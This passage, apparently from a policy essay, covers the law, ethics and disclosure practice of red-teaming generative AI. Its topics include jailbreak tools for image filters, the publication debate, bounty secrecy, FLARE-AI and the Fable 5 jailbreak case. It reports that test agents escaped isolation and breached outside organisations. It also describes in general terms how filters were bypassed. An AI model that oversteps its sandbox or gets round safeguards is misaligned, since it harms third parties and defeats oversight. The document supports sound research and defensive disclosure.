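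In the United States, section 2252A of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to knowingly possess what the statute calls child pornography. Since 2003 the definition has included computer-generated pictures that are indistinguishable from pictures of a real child. People who have fewer than three such images have a defence if they promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, and did not keep or share them. This might protect a tester whose program produced an image by accident, but not a tester who meant to collect and score such images. As of 2025, the section had no defence for safety testing. The Supreme Court struck down a broader ban on synthetic images in 2002, in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, so the constitutional limits are open to argument, but a tester would have to risk prosecution to challenge the law.

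Testers therefore use substitutes. A developer can disconnect the image model, so that it generates no picture, and send written requests to the input filter alone. This shows how many requests get past the filter, but not whether the model would draw the picture or whether the output filter would catch it. Researchers can also test a safeguard on a lawful subject, as Lu and colleagues did when they tested concept erasure on harmless objects and art styles. But a safeguard that reliably removes one subject may fail on another, and researchers can't rule that out without testing the unlawful subject itself.

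### The UK's authorised testers

British law had the same gap. Making an indecent image of a child is an offence, and the law also covers "pseudo-photographs", which look like photographs but may be computer-generated. In November 2025 the government proposed a testing defence as an amendment to a policing bill. The argument for the amendment in the House of Lords was that testers could be prosecuted for creating illegal images during their work (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The defence also covers testing for extreme pornography and for intimate images made without the subject's consent (Hanson, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, 2025).

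The bill became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on 29 April 2026. It lets ministers create the defence through regulations and authorise particular testers under strict conditions. The government's press release, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which works against child sexual abuse images online, as possible authorised testers. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that these testers would be able to check models before release, and that some campaigners wanted the government to do more.

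The defence is much narrower than a safe harbour for good-faith research, because even well-intentioned testers need authorisation beforehand. An academic with a downloaded model gains no protection unless ministers authorise that person or their institution, and nobody can use the defence until the regulations are in force.

The Act also creates an offence of making or possessing a program adapted to produce such images. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* explains that ministers can let relevant organisations possess these programs for testing. The official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* marks the new offence as prospective, meaning it didn't take effect when the bill became law. A briefing by the law firm DWF, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), reports that only certain provisions came into force on 29 June. British testers therefore need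 to check whether the offence and the defence are in force. The older ban on making the images applies in the meantime.

### When a test reaches someone else

A program that rewrites prompts on a disconnected laptop can't affect anybody else, but many test set-ups connect to outside systems. If the judge is a commercial model, for example, the tester uploads every picture to another company, which may prohibit that content too. If a picture is illegal, uploading it may also count as distributing it. AI agents can do more damage, because they can act on other computers without the tester approving each step.

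In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, disclosed that agents in supposedly isolated security tests had reached real organisations. OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency reported that those tests dated back to April.

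Hugging Face knew about the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible, and about three months passed between the earliest of Anthropic's faulty tests and the disclosure. Testers can't assume that a test is isolated just because they designed it to be. They need to test the barrier beforehand, preferably with help from someone who didn't build it, and again whenever the set-up changes. They also need to monitor traffic from outside the test environment, so they can notice a failure and stop the test before a stranger reports it. Records of earlier tests are worth checking too, since the same mistake may have gone unnoticed for months.

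A safe harbour gives little protection when a test affects an organisation that never agreed to it. HackerOne's safe harbour applies only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls, and Longpre and colleagues would require researchers to leave out-of-scope systems alone. The affected organisation can still sue or call the police.

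## Whether publishing attack tools helps defenders or attackers more

A tester who has the provider's permission, stays within the law and affects nobody else during the test can still do harm by publishing the tool afterwards. The Ring-A-Bell researchers released their code publicly, which made it available to both companies trying to improve their filters and people like the persistent evader, who wants a degrading picture of a former colleague. Security researchers have argued since at least the early 2000s about which side gains more from such a release, and AI researchers have adopted much of that argument.

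### The argument for openness

Supporters of publication usually first argue that attackers will find the flaw anyway. In February 2019 OpenAI announced that it would hold back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University then rebuilt the model and published their version to show that a malicious group could do the same (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*). Restrictions might even hurt defenders more than criminals. *On the Ethics of Using LLMs for Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) cites the argument that criminals can get equivalent tools on black markets, which law-abiding testers can't use.

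Secrecy also reduces the pressure to fix a flaw. A provider that expects nobody else to learn of a weakness can put off the repair, especially if the repair would make the product worse. In the early 2000s, software companies often delayed the publication of flaws or threatened to sue the people who found them, and some researchers responded by publishing without telling the company first. A tool that customers and journalists can run themselves is harder for a company to dispute than a written description of a flaw.

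Defenders need the tool again to check whether a fix works, because a filter that blocks all 50 prompts printed in a paper may only recognize their wording. With the tool, defenders can generate 5,000 new prompts and count how many get through.

Other researchers also need to check the results, as they did with Ring-A-Bell, and public code makes this much easier. Zhang and colleagues, whom Happe and Cito quote, released the code for their tests of AI hacking partly for this reason. They argue that hiding code can make a result impossible to reproduce, though they accept that releasing it doesn't guarantee that others will get the same result.

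### The argument for restraint

Running a finished tool takes less work and skill than building one from a description. Someone with only the Ring-A-Bell paper would have to write the program and work out why the first attempts failed. An engineer might manage this in a few weeks, but many people never would. The persistent evader can run a published tool but can't build one, so this person has the attack only if somebody publishes the tool.

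The rebuilt GPT-2 is weak evidence against this, because the students who rebuilt it had training that most would-be misusers lack. Researchers at Endgame, a security company now part of Elastic, made a similar distinction at the time. In *Why we release our security research*, they accept that a state could reproduce GPT-2 but oppose giving the model to every "script kiddie" (slang for someone who runs attack programs without the skill to write them).

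Endgame did publish attack tools of its own, including one that altered malicious files to get past machine-learning detectors. The researchers justified that release by pointing out that attackers would need a lot of effort to use the tool against a real product and had much easier methods. They also published the best defence they knew of. A company can't always do that for a generative model, because a weakness in a trained model may have no complete fix. A provider may also choose a weaker safeguard because the stronger one makes the product worse, as with concept erasure, so a published tool would keep working.

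Publication is also irreversible, because researchers can't recall copies of their code, so withholding it at first leaves them free to decide later. Fang and colleagues, who built AI agents that break into websites, kept their code from the public because they believed the harm from releasing it would outweigh the benefit. Researchers who withhold a tool from the public can still give it to defenders, such as the affected provider or applicants they have checked.

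### Shevlane and Dafoe's factors

The strength of each argument depends on facts that differ between releases. Shevlane and Dafoe list these facts and explain how each one affects whether publishing helps attackers or defenders more. They consider only deliberate misuse and protection against it, so a release that helps attackers more might still be worthwhile for its scientific or economic benefits.

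Publishing helps attackers less if they would have had the knowledge anyway, either by discovering it themselves or by getting it from each other. If attackers share freely, only one of them needs to be capable of discovering it. Researchers often add that another team will publish the same thing soon, but Shevlane and Dafoe think this shouldn't count. If ten teams each publish because the other nine might, all ten will publish, even if they all would have preferred that nobody did. Researchers should therefore ask which decision they would want the whole field to make.

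Attackers can use a publication only if they come across it, understand it and have whatever else the attack requires. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without expensive equipment or years of training. Attackers can also use defensive knowledge. A research team at the University of Washington built Grover, a generator of fake news articles, along with a detector for them. When the team removed the articles that the detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them. An attacker with a copy of a detector could filter articles the same way on their own computer.

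Publishing an attack tool helps defenders only if they didn't already know about the problem and a good defence is possible. It helps more if it gets many people working on the problem. A small change may remove the weakness, or the weakness may be part of how the system works.

Whether publishing a flaw helps defenders depends partly on how easily the fix can be spread. The owner of a website can change its code once and protect every visitor. But when a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems of offices and hotels in 2003, the only complete remedy was to give up master keys, one building at a time. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publishing flaws was normal.

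Publication most helps people who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves, a group Shevlane and Dafoe describe as being in the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls into this zone depends on what the researchers release. A new scientific insight mainly helps experts who were close to finding it. Code mainly helps less skilled people, because experts could rebuild it from the paper, and a very simple tool also helps people with hardly any skill.

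### Why the software argument may not carry over to AI

Shevlane and Dafoe found that AI researchers had borrowed much of their argument about publishing from software security. OpenAI called its gradual release of GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure", using the security profession's term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, also appealed to information security, but to justify publishing his team's language model immediately and in full.

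In software, publication favours defenders, at least once the maker has had time to prepare a patch, because several conditions hold at once. There is a constant supply of flaws, so attackers can probably find one without help. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users.

Other fields lack some of these conditions. Research that helps people make a virus has less defensive value if nobody can develop a vaccine. A centrifuge design helps a country enrich uranium for a bomb but doesn't help its neighbours build better shelters against one.

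AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which can't be patched the way software can. In 2019, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive over the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is too useful to give up. Software might detect fake voices, but this would require monitoring private calls, and the software would sometimes flag real people. Large technology companies also employ many AI researchers, who may be the most likely to make a discovery if it isn't published. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing software flaws does. They call their analysis preliminary, and it relies on examples and reasoning rather than measurements of misuse before and after a release.

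Their main examples are systems that attackers use against the public. An offline attack tool is used against a company's safeguards, which makes it more like a software exploit in one respect. The provider runs the image service on its own computers, so it can update a filter for every user at once. But the update is rarely a complete fix, because a filter that stops this month's prompts may miss next month's. An update also can't undo the social harm once people have seen the degrading picture of the former colleague. The software comparison therefore supports publishing attack tools more strongly than it supported publishing GPT-2, but less strongly than it supports publishing an ordinary software flaw.

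### Two invented releases

Under Shevlane and Dafoe's factors, publishing a tool that prepares prompts using only a text encoder shared by several image services is clearly different from publishing a single prompt that gets past one service's filters.

| | Tool for a shared encoder | Single prompt for one service |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have it anyway? | Only a few, because building it takes skill | Possibly many, because users trade prompts and can find similar ones by trial and error |
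| Can they use it? | Yes, if they can install software and spend live requests | Yes, if they can paste text |
| Can defenders find a solution? | In part, because better filters catch some of the prompts but the tool can make more | Yes for this prompt, though variations may still work |
| Can the solution be spread? | Each affected provider has to act | One provider can block it for everyone |
| What do defenders gain? | A supply of new test prompts | One example |

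An invented example shows how the factors interact. Suppose 10,000 people want prohibited pictures from one of the services. Fifty could devise a working attack without help, 950 could run a published tool but not build one, and 9,000 could only paste a prompt. Everyone with a working attack makes one picture a day.

Publishing the prompt adds 9,950 pictures a day, for a total of 19,900 if the provider blocks it after two days, or zero if the provider blocked it before publication. Publishing the tool adds only 950 a day, but with no defence, the total passes 19,900 on day 21 and keeps growing. The prompt does more damage at first, while the damage from the tool depends mostly on how quickly and effectively providers respond.

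A release can also reduce misuse if it leads to a better filter that stops capable attackers too. If the new filter stops the same share of everyone's attempts, the share it has to stop for the release to break even is:

break-even share = 1 − (attackers without the release ÷ attackers after the release)

In this example, publishing the tool raises the number of attackers from 50 to 1,000, so the new filter has to stop 95% of attempts to bring misuse back to its earlier level. If 500 of the 1,000 could have built the tool themselves, the filter would only have to stop 50%. The calculation favors publication because it assumes that the provider wouldn't have improved its filter otherwise. The two sides disagree so much about whether attackers would have had the tool anyway because the answer can determine whether a mediocre filter is good enough.

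### Who uses published hacking tools

Ordinary hacking tools have a longer record than tools for attacking generative models. Penetration testers use programs that automate parts of a break-in. Developers commonly release these programs as open source, so criminals can use them too.

Paul Litvak of the security company Intezer tried to measure how often criminals use published attack tools. He gathered data on 129 open-source tools, according to Information Security Buzz (2020). Virus Bulletin's *The OST map* describes how the researchers compiled leading tools in many configurations, recorded patterns in the resulting code and searched for them in a database of millions of malware samples. For 29 tools written as scripts, they relied instead on security companies' reports, according to PortSwigger's *Malware cartographers offer their insights*. They then produced a map linking particular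 tools to the groups that used them.

In Intezer's *Advanced Pasta Threat*, Litvak writes that more and more attackers take their capabilities from open-source projects, but that "very little evidence" supports either side of the debate over releasing such tools. His study measures use, and matching code is good evidence of that, but it doesn't show what the attackers would have done without the tools. A gang that copied published code might otherwise have written its own, bought a substitute or given up. The study also leaves out attacks that failed because defenders had practised with the same tools.

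TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack* reports that researchers at Recorded Future, a threat-intelligence company, found more than 10,000 servers used to control malware on victims' machines in 2020. Two penetration-testing programs, Cobalt Strike and Metasploit, accounted for 1,441 and 1,122 of them, about a quarter of the total. TechRadar adds that the researchers attributed the popularity of such tools to graphical interfaces and thorough documentation, which even relatively inexperienced attackers can follow. This fits the argument that packaging matters. But several of the groups using these tools were state-sponsored and could presumably have built their own software, so published tools also save skilled attackers work.

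Cobalt Strike's makers sell the tool commercially and often check buyers' backgrounds. Even so, cracked copies became a preferred way for ransomware groups and states to deploy malware, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*. In April 2023 Microsoft and two partners announced a court order against the servers hosting these copies. *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (2019), a blog post defending open tools, claims that most Cobalt Strike servers on the open internet ran cracked copies, and takes this as proof that people get around restricted sales. This is fair evidence that vetting doesn't stop everyone, but it can't show that vetting achieves nothing, because nobody knows how many more criminals would have used the program if it had been free.

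Researchers who build AI hacking tools haven't filled these gaps. Happe and Cito reviewed papers on 15 such prototypes. Thirteen mentioned ethics and ten released their code. The most common justification, given in nine papers, was that defenders must prepare. But only two cited evidence that attackers were already using language models, and only three offered concrete advice on detection or repair. One paper reported that its system completed multistage attacks in five of ten test networks, then argued in its ethics section that the system's few capabilities limited the harm it could do.

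Happe and Cito favour openness themselves, and they wrote or co-wrote three of the papers they reviewed. They say they know of no academic research on the ethics of open-source penetration-testing tools, although releasing them is common practice. The security industry's habit of publishing these tools is therefore weak evidence that doing so is safe.

### Microsoft's lawsuit over its image service

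In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that people were using access keys stolen from paying customers to make prohibited images with its Azure OpenAI Service, which gives businesses access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft sued in Virginia that December. Its *Amended Complaint* (2025) names four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and alleges that their network made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

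Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network in which creators wrote the tools, providers adapted and supplied them, often at different levels of service and payment, and users made the pictures. According to the complaint, less skilled users could use stolen keys without writing code. If that is true, a few skilled people made misuse possible for others, much as advocates of restraint would predict. But these are one side's allegations, and the preliminary orders that let Microsoft seize a website don't decide whether they are true.

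According to the complaint, the defendants designed the software themselves, so the case doesn't show criminals adopting a published research tool. Users also needed stolen keys to use the software. By Shevlane and Dafoe's second factor, releasing a tool that requires something so hard to get should help fewer attackers than releasing one that works with a free account.

Some details support the argument for openness. Microsoft reported in May 2025 that the users reworked blocked prompts and shared techniques for getting past the filters. They didn't need a researcher to publish a method. Microsoft closed the bypasses and strengthened its safeguards only after the network had made its pictures. An earlier test by outsiders might have revealed the same weaknesses with less harm, whether the testers published their findings or sent them to Microsoft privately.

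Criminals also package tools for other kinds of fraud. When Microsoft shut down 338 websites belonging to a phishing service in September 2025, it said that such simple tools put cybercrime within reach of virtually anyone. Help Net Security's *Microsoft disrupts phishing network behind more than a billion scam messages* (2026) reports that the people behind three phishing kits had helped send over a billion messages to more than 75,000 organisations since January 2026. Their customers bought ready-made templates and access to hacked or fraudulently obtained cloud accounts.

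Both sides can cite these cases. The number of messages suggests that a convenient tool greatly increases misuse, which is a reason for researchers not to supply one. But criminals built and sold these kits themselves, so researchers withholding their own tools wouldn't have prevented them. This argument is strongest where misuse is profitable. Criminals have less reason to build a polished tool for someone like the persistent evader, who wants a single picture and may not pay much for it, so a free research tool could make more difference in that case.

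### Whether published attacks have led to better safeguards

Defenders benefit most clearly from published attacks by using them as tests. Developers of new concept-erasure methods, for example, tested their work with Ring-A-Bell's prompts, which is more convincing than using tests they designed themselves. But the tests were on models that researchers could run themselves, and some of the erasure methods still failed most of the time.

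Connecting a publication with an improvement to a commercial service is harder, since developers often leave out the details of their fixes. OpenAI strengthened DALL·E 2 against sexual images after learning of the problem privately from testers it had invited. Ring-A-Bell still had some success against DALL·E 3 two years after the paper appeared, so publication evidently hadn't led to a complete defence, although it might have had more success if OpenAI had never heard of the attack.

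Much of the case for openness therefore still depends on evidence from software security. Researchers have shown that published AI attacks are useful for testing, but the claims that publicity speeds up repairs and that the repairs last come mainly from experience with software patches. The case for restraint also relies on evidence from software security, since Litvak and Recorded Future counted conventional hacking tools. People who break into networks may differ from people who want forbidden pictures.

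Providers could measure some of this directly. Ring-A-Bell's prompts are unreadable and fairly easy to recognise, so a company with old logs could count how many arrived each week before and after the code became public, to see whether the release brought in more attackers. It could also count how many got through before and after each change to its filters, to see whether its response kept attackers out.

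## Reporting a flaw to the developer before publishing it

Researchers who find an attack can report it privately to the developer before publishing it, which security specialists call coordinated disclosure. The developer confirms the flaw, rates its severity and fixes it, and the finder publishes after the fix or after an agreed delay, traditionally a few months. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has handled software flaws this way since 1988, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. If a flaw affects several companies, the centre coordinates the fixes among them, and no single company can suppress the finding indefinitely.

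Reporting a flaw to the developer before publishing it suits software because a software flaw usually has an identifiable owner, appears whenever someone repeats the same steps and disappears when a programmer corrects the code. A flaw in a trained model may have none of these properties.

### How a trained model complicates each step

Suppose a tester prepares a type of prompt with an offline tool, tries it on three image services and gets nude pictures of real adults from all of them. The weakness may be in a text encoder that these services share with others the tester hasn't tried. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) asks people who find a flaw in several AI services to send each company a separate report. Filling in forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).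 If the weakness is in an open-weight model, the publisher can release a corrected version but can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

The developer then has to reproduce the result. If the prompt works 10% of the time and the developer tries it five times, there is a 59% chance that every attempt will fail. A useful report includes the number of attempts and successes, the date and the version of the service. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that developers also need to know how the user reached the model, since the same model may be available on a website, through a programming interface and inside another company's product. Most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box.

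Rating a flaw's severity is harder when the developer and the finder have opposite interests. A developer that boasts of its safeguards has a reason to understate how serious a jailbreak is, while a finder who wants a reward or a reputation may gain by overstating it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers often grade jailbreaks by unpublished criteria, and that a finding one company puts in its top category might barely interest another.

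A reported flaw may have no complete fix. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says it is "probably impossible" to make any AI model fully robust to jailbreaks. Developers can add a filter for the reported technique, but a stricter filter also blocks more harmless requests. The flaw may return if the developer later loosens the filter to let more of those requests through, or replaces the model behind it with one that responds differently. A developer can guard against this by keeping the reported prompts and rerunning them before each release, much as OpenAI did with some of its red-teamers' findings.

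It is difficult for the person who finds a flaw and the developer to agree on how long to delay publication, because a filter that stops most of the attack prompts leaves them arguing about whether the flaw is fixed. With ordinary software, the release of a patch gives them an obvious date. When Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, it aims to share the details publicly after 30 days for the more serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or after a patch is released. It sets no such deadline for people who find flaws in its own systems, and asks them to stay silent until it gives written notice. The comparison is a little unfair because the deadlines are for ordinary software, but a finder with no deadline has little leverage if the company is slow.

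Publishing a flaw can hurt a company that has done nothing wrong. If one of three image services repairs its filter in a week and the tester then publishes the prompts, users can try them on the other two. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that people who find flaws describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or the agreed delay has passed, and keep the full prompts and harmful outputs secret.

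### Which reports developers accept

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that most developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, which cover conventional security flaws instead. Both have experience of reporting jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so they know the process well but would also benefit from better reporting channels.

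OpenAI and Anthropic have been described as the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, but Anthropic also excludes jailbreaks from its main programme. Its bug-bounty policy of May 2026 puts jailbreaks and harmful content "out of scope", and its 2025 disclosure policy excludes adversarial testing of its models. Both policies still invite people to report jailbreaks by email, with enough detail for the company to replicate them. Anthropic promises to acknowledge vulnerability reports within three business days, but it is unclear whether this promise, or the safe harbour in the same policies, covers excluded jailbreaks.

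Other developers also redirect such reports. Longpre and colleagues found that Google's reward programme accepts three of the four types of prompt attack it defines and sends content violations elsewhere. They also list an OpenAI form for reporting harmful content, separate from its bounty. Researchers often have no way to find out whether anybody has read their report of a jailbreak, but if an inbox or a form counts, it is too strong to say that they often have no way to send one.

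In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI through the email address its bounty programme gives for model problems. He included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) argues that a company needs more than an email address, and recommends an interface where people can report flaws anonymously and stay in touch while the company reproduces and fixes them.

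Google thinks a disclosure programme is the wrong solution because fixing these problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", as quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave. It relies instead on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and found that they could mark a response as unsafe or report it as illegal, but couldn't explain the method that produced it. They also dispute that repairs must be slow, since some techniques let developers block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

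Google is right that nobody can promise a complete fix. That is a good reason not to set a fixed deadline for repairing a jailbreak, but a weak reason to refuse a description of how it works. A company that needs years to solve the general problem can use the report to build a filter in the meantime.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some developers also worry about lawsuits. A written record of a danger could later help a plaintiff show that the company knew about it and was negligent, so leaving a report unanswered may be safer for the company than confirming it. Legal scholars have warned of this incentive since 2024. Their essay doesn't show that any particular report went unanswered for this reason, and reports could also go unanswered because a safety team is understaffed.

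### Bounties and secrecy agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for certain jailbreaks through bounty programmes that researchers must apply to join. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Participants get free access to a model with the current safeguards and can submit reports at any time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe both companies' bounties as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but Anthropic's page limits its programme to biology, and neither scope includes methods for making prohibited images.

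The complaint about secrecy is accurate for Anthropic. Participants in its programme must sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not reveal any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without the company's consent. They may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it. Anthropic alone decides what qualifies, using an internal grading rubric. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI's terms are similarly broad and cover "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

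Secrecy is easy to defend before a fix, because criminals could use the jailbreak. There is also some reason to keep the exact prompts secret afterwards, since variations may still work and other companies may not have fixed their models. But a confidentiality agreement that covers everything also stops the finder from telling those companies. Anthropic says in its ordinary disclosure policy that it will never try to restrict reports of similar flaws to other organisations, yet people who submit a jailbreak through its biology bounty need permission to mention it elsewhere. They would also need permission to warn the public if the flaw returned after an update.

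Some capable testers may refuse these terms. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, has asked why anyone would sign an agreement just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite Hacker News users who raised similar objections to an OpenAI bounty, though a few forum comments can't show how many people decided not to apply. But without a bounty, a dishonest finder has more reason to sell a jailbreak on a black market, a risk Anthropic has acknowledged.

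Anthropic's newer programme, for cybersecurity jailbreaks in its model Claude Fable 5, is more open than its earlier one. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a secrecy agreement. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, finders may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may tell other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because the newer programme followed a dispute between Anthropic and the US government over the same model.

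They want developers to limit secrecy agreements to harmful outputs and full prompts, with exceptions for telling governments and other affected developers. They also want developers to publish their grading criteria and allow appeals to an independent expert. In the long run, they propose an outside clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them and alert every affected company at the same time. It would also publish how long each developer takes to fix its flaws, which would give slow companies a reason to fix them sooner.

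### FLARE-AI and the attempt to send one report to everyone

Part of that clearinghouse exists as a prototype. *Position: In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) called for shared infrastructure to distribute reports of AI flaws, and in July 2026 researchers from several universities and organisations released FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system intended to distribute them.

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 ways of reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security agencies and incident databases. Only three let people report anonymously. Nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms ranged from seven fields for OpenAI's security bounty to 53 for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Only two forms had a question about whether the finder had published the flaw or planned to, although recipients said they needed this information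 to decide which reports were urgent.

The researchers then consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Nine worked for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 14 were academics. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted enough detail to act on. Some of the security researchers tested early versions of the form on real flaws they had already found, and their complaints about unclear terms and missing options led to changes. Most of the organisations consulted were North American or European.

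FLARE-AI's compromise is a form with up to 30 fields, six of them required, that shows people only the questions relevant to their case. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The system then produces a standardised report that other software can read, and suggests developers, agencies and databases that should receive it. The finder chooses among them, or downloads the report and sends it independently. FLARE-AI doesn't store a copy by default, so an attacker who broke in wouldn't find a collection of unrepaired flaws to steal. However, sending a working attack to more recipients increases the risk that it leaks.

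CERT/CC, one of the recipients, takes reports through its existing platform for software flaws, where specialists review them and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies (Carnegie Mellon University, *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*). The centre can also issue a CVE number, a public catalogue identifier that lets everyone refer to the same flaw. OpenAI (2025) already assigns these numbers to technical security flaws in its own products. Lauren McIlvenny, who advised the project, points out that a person who finds a problem in one model usually isn't checking whether other companies' products share it.

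If the finder answers yes to the question about child sexual abuse material, FLARE-AI doesn't accept the report and directs the person to the appropriate authorities. A tester who attached such an image as evidence could commit an offence, and so could the recipient. Of the 12 systems in the comparison, Longpre and colleagues credit only the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, with guidance on such material, though they note that Google sends researchers to its form for illegal content.

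When Zhu and colleagues announced the release on 1 July 2026, FLARE-AI was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Its developers have yet to measure whether it increases the number of reports or speeds up repairs. It also can't make companies respond. Someone at each company still has to read the report, which in some cases arrives by email.

### How one report took Claude Fable 5 offline

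On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work under Project Glasswing. Fable 5, with stronger safeguards, went on general release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, government bodies, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards before the release without finding a universal jailbreak.

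Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report, and on 12 June it used its export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone, three days after their release.

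Anthropic complied but disputed the severity. It said the government's letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. After reviewing the Amazon report, the company found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, could also produce the demonstration. It argued that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

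Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government, Amazon and other partners. It also worked with the government to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests. The company reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

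The technology site Tom's Hardware points out that the classifier detects the request but doesn't remove the model's ability to find the vulnerabilities. If the classifier missed one attempt in 100, and the misses were independent, an attacker would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts. Anthropic says that any answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help a cyberattacker. The 99% figure applies only to the technique in the report, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would handle a variation.

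Most of what the public knows about the case comes from Anthropic, which had a strong commercial interest in calling the flaw minor. Techzine agrees that it was minor in *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, but admits to knowing very little about the specifics. The government may have had concerns it didn't publish. Anthropic also doesn't say in its two posts whether Amazon told it about the flaw before the government found out, so it is unclear whether anyone tried coordinated disclosure first.

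The case shows that the usual steps can happen out of order. The government acted before agreeing with the developer on how serious the flaw was, and the repair came after the suspension. Anthropic has since promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks. Fortune (2026) reports that the company will also let federal authorities test its most advanced models before release, and work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way to score jailbreaks.

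### The draft severity scale

Anthropic published an early draft of that scoring system after Fable 5 returned, having worked on it with its Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four scores:

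- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. If this score is zero, the jailbreak rates CJS-0 whatever the other scores would have been.
- **Breadth** is the number of different attacks or targets for which the same technique works.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little skill and effort someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

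The sum sets a minimum level. Reviewers can't lower it, but they can raise it, for instance if no quick fix is possible or the jailbreak revealed a dangerous flaw in widely used software. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from Anthropic's draft, ranging from CJS-0 for a textbook exercise to CJS-4 for a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many kinds of attack.

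Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before then, when no other tool could, would have been rated severe because it gave attackers a major advantage. The same jailbreak would be rated zero today, because every scanner already detects the flaw and the jailbreak gives attackers nothing new.

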